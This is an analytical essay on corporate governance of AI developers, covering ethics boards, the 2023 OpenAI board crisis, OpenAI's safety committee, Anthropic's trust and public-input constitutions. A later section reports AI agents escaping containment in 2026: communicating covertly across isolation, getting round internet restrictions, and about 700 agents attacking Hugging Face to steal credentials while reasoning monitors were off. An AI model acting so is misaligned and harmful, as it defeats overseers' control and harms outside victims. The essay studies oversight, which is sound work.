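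The only decision that tested the council was who should sit on it. Mobile World Live reported that Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist, resigned within a week because he didn't think the council was the "right forum". On 1 April thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove James over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) noted that the start-up's head worked with drones, which revived worries about military uses of AI. Google closed the council on 4 April.

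The employees had no formal say over the council, but Google needed them far more than it needed the council's advice. A body meant to bring together different values will probably include someone whom another group finds unacceptable. The employees might have tolerated James more easily if conservatives had chosen her to represent them and the employees had chosen a representative too. Instead, Google chose every member and was blamed for every choice. The episode provides little evidence about safety, because the council never had a product to judge.

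### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

For several years, Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and other police equipment, had an ethics board of experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board could only advise. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. At other times, Axon rejected the board's advice.

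In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use them only where a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. The vote may have been a mistake, since a drone that replaced a gun could have saved a life. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need.

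Weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded with a much larger plan, as Barrett recounted in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022). Axon would station armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. The board had never reviewed this plan, and its members pleaded with the company not to announce it. MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that Smith believed the drones could save lives and wanted the public to discuss them.

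Axon announced the plan on 2 June. By 6 June it had paused the project and nine of the board's 12 or 13 members had resigned (reports differ on the total). Eight people had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not opposed it. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, complained that Smith was "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

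It isn't clear how much the resignations contributed to the pause. The EFF (2022), a digital rights group with a lawyer who had sat on the board, thanked both the board and the many people who had protested on social media. The resignations probably did add pressure, because they showed the public that people who knew Axon's plans well no longer trusted the company.

Resigning gives board members practical power, but each member can use it only once, and it works only if the company cares about its reputation. It also leaves fewer critics inside. Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. A board veto over the trial might not have helped either, because Smith could have argued that the school plan was a different project, so the veto would have had to cover armed drones in general.

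### A safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with a stronger role. In a 2023 paper for the British government, Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021. The two companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. Their staff recorded the model's risks, including the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately. It listed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, among the models that had gone through the joint process.

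The board represented two companies that both stood to profit from a release, and nobody on it represented users or the public. In the invented release example, founders and investors approved every release because they too stood to profit.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, told The New York Times that the safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

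Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. But in a 2023 paper, Microsoft credited the joint board with reviewing GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with Shaw's account. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms.

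Later reporting supports Kokotajlo on the main point. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised a New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied the test, then confirmed it. In 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that its chat tests in India began in late 2020 with "earlier models". Both accounts could be true if Microsoft changed the model partway through.

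OpenAI could warn Microsoft but apparently couldn't stop it. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine. The two companies were formally required to review a release together, but in practice Microsoft could release alone, as it could under the most permissive voting rule, which lets any one group release.

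The test produced strange answers but no known disaster, and nobody can say whether a proper review would have caught the problem. The case is therefore better evidence about enforcement than about the value of review. A review board needs a way to find out that a product is in use without relying on confused customers to report it.

### Five days in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had far more formal power than any of these bodies. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later created a for-profit company to raise money, but the charity's board kept control of the company. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported.

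By November 2023 the board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three outside members were McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

According to RTÉ, Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He put his case in a 52-page memo, which the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows he sent only to the three independent directors. On 17 November, Sutskever and these directors dismissed Altman, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman from the board.

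The directors had not warned the staff or investors. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". Microsoft then announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned.

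The directors had the only votes, but OpenAI depended on people who had none:

| Group | Vote on the dismissal | What OpenAI needed from it |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Yes | Legal consent to any change of leadership |
| Staff | No | The skill to build and run its models |
| Microsoft | No | Supercomputers, and money after a $10 billion investment that year |
| Other investors | No | More money |

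OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also discussed a merger after the dismissal. Sutskever told lawyers that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. A merger might have given the directors new managers and engineers, but the companies didn't merge. Altman returned on 21 November, four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

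Employees supported Altman's return for different reasons, probably including money. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Joshua Achiam, another employee, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). If OpenAI had collapsed, such shares would have been worth much less.

Some employees who cared about safety also wanted the board to resign. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed the letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, according to a press report on Sarkari Forms. Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but refused to sign because the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace them, as thezvi recounted in *OpenAI #8*. After Microsoft's offer, keeping Altman out no longer meant that OpenAI would continue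 under a more cautious leader. Most of the staff might instead have done the same work inside a larger company, with no nonprofit board above them.

### What the dispute was about

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because it was worried about the safety of OpenAI's products, the company's finances or how fast it was developing its models. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

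WilmerHale also criticised how the directors dismissed Altman. They acted quickly and without a full inquiry, gave him no chance to answer their concerns and did not warn important stakeholders. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

These findings make it hard to describe the dismissal as an attempt to stop a dangerous model. But the new board chose what to publish, and OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI kept the full report private. The new directors had already decided to work with Altman, so they had a reason to prefer a summary that closed the matter.

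More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that the board had "real doubts" about what he told it. She had also begun to doubt that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board, blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had treated him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

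McCauley's account is compatible with WilmerHale's. The directors may have worried that they wouldn't hear about a dangerous model, even if they had no complaint about any particular one. Board members who don't work at a company learn about its tests mostly from its managers, so a dishonest chief executive would weaken their control over safety, whatever the dispute was about.

Musk's lawyer claimed more specifically that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer still had to prove this when David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid to testify, gave his opinion that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

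The jury never decided whether any of this was true. After three weeks of testimony, it took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The deadline was the first question on the verdict form, and the jurors did not answer the others, according to The Decoder (2026). The witnesses also had reasons to present events in their own favour. McCauley had lost her seat, Altman was defending his job, and Musk owned a competing AI company.

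### Did shared control fail?

Many people took the crisis as proof that a public-interest board can't restrain an AI company. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but they had to reverse the decision within days. A board with a veto over releases might not do much better.

But before the crisis, four OpenAI directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent, which was formally closer to control by one group, a small board, than to control shared among several. On this second reading, the directors lost because they had excluded the people whose cooperation they needed. Landemore and Tasioulas add that the directors never properly explained themselves. Decision-makers who have to give reasons can at least persuade people. Without a proper explanation, OpenAI's employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation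 they couldn't check.

The second reading better explains the speed of the collapse. WilmerHale found that the directors warned nobody, and the staff and Microsoft reversed the decision without needing a vote. Sharing the decision might not have made OpenAI safer, though. Staff and investors with board seats would probably have blocked the dismissal, which would have avoided the crisis but left Altman in charge with the same complaints against him. Consulting them in secret would also have been difficult, because Altman could have heard of the plan and organised against it.

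The directors also made the decision most likely to unite the other groups against them. Removing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's job and shares. Holding back one model for three months would have put much less at risk, and some staff might have supported it. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that a board would lose a fight over a release.

OpenAI gave its new board more formal power over such decisions. In December 2023 it adopted a safety framework that let the directors reverse management's choices, ETV Bharat reported. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI broke up two teams, one preparing for very advanced AI and the other working on keeping such systems under human control. Since October 2025 a safety committee within the nonprofit has had explicit authority to halt a release, according to Stokel-Walker's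 *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), but it too would need the company's staff to carry out its order.

Staff and investors wouldn't necessarily have represented the people a dangerous model might hurt. The nonprofit's directors were supposed to, but nobody with practical power supported them. The American nuclear industry's institute was in a better position when it confronted the owners of the Peach Bottom plant, because a federal regulator had already shut the reactors. In November 2023, no American regulator had comparable power over an AI developer.

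## Who can stop a frontier AI system now, and has anyone done so?

Three years after OpenAI's directors lost a dispute with its staff and investors, OpenAI and Anthropic have each given an outside body lasting power over the company. A charitable foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and one of the foundation's committees can halt a release. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, while the seven founders hold a majority of the other votes. At Google, Meta and xAI, the founders have enough votes to replace directors who resist them.

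| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who chooses the directors | Who can inspect | Who could overrule management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he names | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee; outside assessors | The safety committee |
| Anthropic | Unclear from its prospectus | A trust chooses most; the founders largely decide the rest | The board; outside testers it admits | The board |
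| Google | Its executives | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes | The board; outside testers it admits | The board, unless the founders object |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and his executives | Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | The board; outside testers it admits | Nobody, if Zuckerberg insists |
| xAI | Elon Musk and his executives | Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | Outside testers it admits | Nobody, if Musk insists |

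Page and Brin would normally have to act together, but they probably count as one stakeholder group because they have much the same interest in Google.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he has named, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

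The committee's power became part of a legal agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and see whatever the directors regularly see.

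The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. Unlike the developer in the invented release example, they are supposed to count everyone's gains and losses.

The rule may be hard to follow, because the same directors must consider profits again on the next agenda item. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

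The attorneys general also have continuing rights. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change who controls the company, change the company's mission, or reduce its own power to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter.

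None of these rights lets an attorney general block a model. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". That includes anyone a dangerous model might harm, but she is entitled to advance warning of major changes to the company's governance, not of new models. If OpenAI broke the California agreement, California's attorney general could go to court in San Francisco, but the company might release a model well before a judge ruled.

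### The same people on both boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who didn't also sit on the company's board, so the foundation could not have removed the company's directors without votes from those same directors. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that two newer members of both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

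The attorneys general had foreseen part of this problem and gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit that also works on alignment. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board without voting.

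Christiano can probably judge a model's test results better than most directors could. But he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not take part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, so the government's testers lost his help when the foundation gained it. Few people have his knowledge, so formally independent overseers may compete for the same experts.

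OpenAI probably does not share control over the choice of directors, because nearly everyone on the foundation's board is also on the company's. The case for shared control is stronger for releases, because at least two members of the safety committee have no seat on the company's board, and the committee can stop a release without Altman's consent.

The committee may struggle to use this power. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The foundation had no chief executive either.

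Under the California agreement, if the foundation and the company disagree about the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. A shortage of staff may therefore mean that the foundation hasn't asked for more. Most of the directors who would have to ask also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay.

OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public could lead to changes in this arrangement. The California agreement doesn't require the foundation to keep the special shares that give it control, and its board may decide to give them up. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure put off investors, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

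### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its unusual structure depends mainly on two special shares that pay their holders nothing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how they work.

The seven founders jointly own a company that holds one of the special shares. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

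Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' ordinary holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. The founders can therefore win a general vote with a small part of the ownership. Public investors together can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, and business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

Investors' weak voting power may be good for safety, because it removes one source of pressure to release models quickly. But Anthropic still needs investors' money and its partners' computers, and its founders may be more hopeful about AI than most people.

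The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other special share, which it can use to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four had taken their seats by late October 2026. Neil Shah runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

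These people are distinguished, but none is known mainly for AI safety research, so they probably need expert staff as much as OpenAI's committee does.

The trustees' independence is also hard to judge. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission or might make the trustees less independent. If trustees pick successors who think as they do, the trust could keep the founders' outlook long after the founders have gone. Investors and users have no say in who becomes a trustee.

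### Does the trust control Anthropic's board?

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had all advised Anthropic on the design, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board "over time". The trust gained that majority in April 2026, when it filled the last of its four places on the seven-member board. By early October one of the four was empty again, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three others, who were founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and a representative of investors. Under the charter that loops analysed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side would have won any vote that split the trust's directors from the other three.

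Accounts differ on how directors are chosen after the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, and Stokel-Walker report that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. A more precise Associated Press article, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust alone elects three directors and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

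If the Associated Press is right, neither side has a majority, and the seventh director casts the deciding vote when they disagree, much as the users did in the invented example. The trust and the founders would both have to accept that person, so the director might be careful and moderate, or might merely avoid conflict with either side.

The two sides might also fail to agree on anyone, leaving a seat empty and three directors on each side. If nobody could break the tie, a motion to stop a release would fail and managers could go ahead with it. The founders hold the senior management jobs, so they would lose less from a deadlock than the trust would.

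The trust has no direct way to stop a model. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy, Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports. It also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* notes. If the leaders ignored them, the trustees would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to intervene, and the model could already have been released by then.

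Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, but that its terms are undisclosed. Any such power must be narrow, because the trust's share generally carries a vote only on directors.

It isn't clear who makes the final decision on a release at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule sending the decision to the board. The directors could probably claim it, since a board supervises management, but they would first have to know that a dangerous release was coming. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer on this point because a named committee has express power to halt a specified kind of decision.

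Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has created a class of shares for employees other than the founders, which Popular AI reports will let them vote on specified protections. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, and a formal vote might give Anthropic's staff a way to object without doing that. But the votes cover limited matters, and many of the employees voting will also own ordinary shares that would lose value if the company held back a product.

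### Who could remove the trust?

The trust's share has no expiry date, but a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out in 2024. The critique also argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

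Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops examined the structure in October. The company's charter didn't let other shareholders overrule the trust. It allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by large majorities. From this, loops inferred that any way of ending the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished agreement.

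The listing may have changed who could use such a clause. Suppose ending the trust took two-thirds of the general vote and the founders' special share counted. The founders would start with 50.1% and need about a third of the remaining votes, some of which they already own. With an 85% threshold, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes. Outside investors, with 49.9% at most, couldn't remove the trust alone under either threshold.

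On those assumptions, the founders would have gained the most influence over whether the trust survived, although one of its main purposes is to restrain them. A rule that counted each class of shares separately would protect the trust better. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that the founders can't change it alone.

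Shareholders' power to end the trust can be useful, because trustees can make mistakes or lose touch with the company, and investors who have a lawful remedy may be less likely to use threats. But a board member may hesitate to vote to shelve the company's most profitable model if she knows that the founders and a third of other shareholders could abolish the body that appointed her.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In April 2026, it gained a majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He was well qualified and nobody opposed him, so his appointment doesn't show whether the trust could appoint a director the founders disliked.

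### The stops and pauses of 2026

OpenAI's committee has used its powers at least a little. In court in spring 2026, Kolter testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested" that a model be delayed, and that its questions or requests for data had caused delays on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that nobody at the company had resisted.

This is the best available evidence that a body outside an AI company's management has slowed a release. Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. A decision to block a major product would be a much harder test of whether OpenAI respects the committee.

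OpenAI's larger decisions in 2026 seem to have come from inside the company. In August it paused some training and testing because Astra, an unreleased model, was approaching what OpenAI calls "critical" hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Early reports credited that decision to the company's own tests and staff, and didn't mention the foundation's committee.

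The committee may still have mattered. Managers who expect a veto may stop a model themselves to avoid the embarrassment, so an effective veto might never be used. Similarly, American nuclear operators listened to their own institute partly because a regulator backed it. But OpenAI had many other reasons to be careful by September, including public criticism and the risk of legal action. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what managers planned to do before they heard from the committee.

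The decisions before the July attack on Hugging Face are more troubling, because people noticed warning signs and work continued. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

- From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised board inside its systems.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
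- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.
- The agents then found another way out. About 700 of them joined a weekend attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running during these tests.

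Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before July. Its clearest power is to halt a release, but these models did their damage before release. Its approval right over "safety and security" might also have covered the tests, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines those words. Even if it did cover them, a committee that meets from time to time could hardly have reviewed each decision, so the staff on duty on 27 June needed the right to stop the test and the confidence to use it.

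Board-level control could still have helped indirectly. A committee could have required monitors on every test of a dangerous ability, or ruled that any escape would automatically stop the work until an independent review. Under the second rule, the crash on 4 July would have stopped the tests at least temporarily. Restarting them would have required a second group's consent, and the earlier calculations suggest that requiring several approvals protects people most at that stage.

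OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to explain what the committee knew about the attack, what staff it has, and when it has delayed or halted a model. Those facts would show more about the committee's real power than further changes to its formal authority would.

### What outsiders can stop

People outside these companies have gained more access, but little power over releases. The four organisations with embedded evaluators at OpenAI can inspect its work and report dangerous flaws to managers, but OpenAI could still release the model. Embedded evaluators have lasting access similar to an employee's, so they should at least be harder to mislead than testers who see a finished model for a few days. They would have more influence if their contracts let them warn the foundation, a regulator or the public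 without the company's permission.

Government testers in the United States and Britain have skills and secret information that most outsiders lack, but they too mostly advise, and the company decides what to do with the advice.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes a little further on paper. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. At Meta and xAI, a board committee would change little in practice if the founder could replace its members.

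Not For Private Gain explains that under California's SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow the safety framework it published to comply with the law. The penalties give the state a reason to investigate and encourage the company to follow its framework, but they also encourage it to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework for legal purposes. Its older Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing any model that reaches critical ability in certain fields, and also covers models used only inside the company. The newer framework lacks the requirement to stop development and largely covers models released to outsiders.

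If holding back a model would cost a developer billions, a much smaller fine for breaking a promise may not prevent its release, because the developer can pay the fine and go ahead. A law that banned release without independent approval would be closer to a veto, if someone could enforce it before the model was released.

Legislators have considered stronger outside checks. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection could have attracted developers, but any developer willing to go without it could have released an uncertified model. Audits under legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 can expose weaknesses, but they stop a release only if failing the audit makes the release unlawful or drives away the developer's customers, insurers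 or investors.

If developers choose and pay private certifiers, a certifier that often refuses approval may lose business to a more lenient one. A state could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers itself and collecting their fees from the whole industry.

Hugging Face had the clearest effect of any outsider in July, though it had no right to inspect or stop anything. It noticed that somebody had broken into its systems, told the police and made the attack public. OpenAI then discovered that its own agents were responsible. This is an argument for requiring developers and their victims to report incidents promptly, though a report comes too late if the harm can't be undone.

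Stock market rules may help a little too. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Anthropic would have to answer far more questions from investors if its shares were publicly traded, according to Boston 25 News. But investors have more reason to ask about lawsuits and lost sales than about harm to strangers that the company will never have to pay for.

### Are the developers with divided control safer?

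If divided control makes a developer more careful, OpenAI and Anthropic should have better safety records than Google, Meta and xAI, but the available evidence is too poor to tell whether they do.

A study published in December 2025 scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. Scores for risk governance, meaning how a company organises responsibility for risk, ranged from 7% to 49%, and Anthropic scored highest. This is weak evidence that dividing control makes AI safer. If only Anthropic and OpenAI divided control at all, and dividing control made no difference to the scores, one of them would still come top one time in six. Such a study may also give companies credit for independent oversight, in which case the score partly measures divided control itself rather than its effects.

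More importantly, the study scored documents, and OpenAI's experience shows how far practice can differ from them. Its Preparedness Framework contained no detailed safeguards for models with a critical level of ability, so OpenAI was meant to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI declared Astra critical in hacking while the April 2025 version was still in force. The company then chose safeguards for Astra as it went along. These may have been good, but nobody could have predicted them from the framework.

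Actual incidents would be better evidence. In 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of the five developers with divided control, while the founders of Google and Meta can outvote everyone else. OpenAI has the clearest outside veto of the five, yet Not For Private Gain considers its case arguably the most serious. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the companies had accidentally left agents in a test environment that wasn't properly sealed off.

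A simple count of incidents would be misleading, as it was for minor injuries in American coal mines. A developer that runs thousands of agents through hacking tests learns more about its models than one that runs a few, but it also has more chances for an agent to escape. OpenAI's case became public partly because the victim noticed, and a less noticeable intrusion elsewhere might never have become known.

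To compare rates, researchers would need to know how many hours each company's agents had run, how difficult the tests were, how well the company monitored its agents and which incidents it had to disclose. They would also need to account for the models' abilities, since a weak model may stay in a poor sandbox only because it can't get out. xAI has no known case, which could mean that its agents were better contained or that nobody had looked as hard.

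## Does public input into a model's rules make the model safer?

AI companies differ in so many ways that researchers can learn little from their safety records about the effect of who controls them. It is much easier to compare two versions of the same model, trained the same way except that one is given rules from the developer and the other is given rules from members of the public. In the closest comparison of this kind, the version with the public's rules was less biased but not clearly less harmful. Nobody has tested whether such rules reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

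### How public views get into a model

Developers use human opinions to train models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then rewards the main model for answers that the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses them to judge which answer is better.

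Members of the public can supply the choices or the principles, but someone still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine their views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements.

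| Step | What the participants did | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Answered screening questions | To include only Americans who had heard of generative AI, with a typical mix of age, gender, income and region |
| Collect | Wrote 1,127 statements | 21 opening examples, and which statements to delete or reword (275 remained) |
| Vote | Cast 38,252 votes | That everyone had to vote on 30 statements before adding any |
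| Select | Nothing | The formula for measuring agreement, and the cut-off |
| Write the rules | Nothing | How to merge similar statements and turn them into instructions |
| Train | Nothing | The model, the data and the training method |
| Test | Nothing | Which tests to run |

The participants' role ended with the vote. Even before the vote, the researchers removed some requests they thought a constitution couldn't deliver, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

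The formula for selecting statements gave minorities some protection. Software sorted the participants into two groups of people who tended to vote alike. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. Suppose one group contained two-thirds of the participants and all of them agreed with a statement, but only 20% of the other group did. About 73% of participants would support the statement, but its score would be 0.2, and it needed about 0.72 to become a rule. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

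### One model, two constitutions

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. They kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

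The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school maths, and the developer's model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. People who tried both found them about equally helpful. The public model's clear improvement was in social bias, which researchers tested by checking whether a model relied on stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

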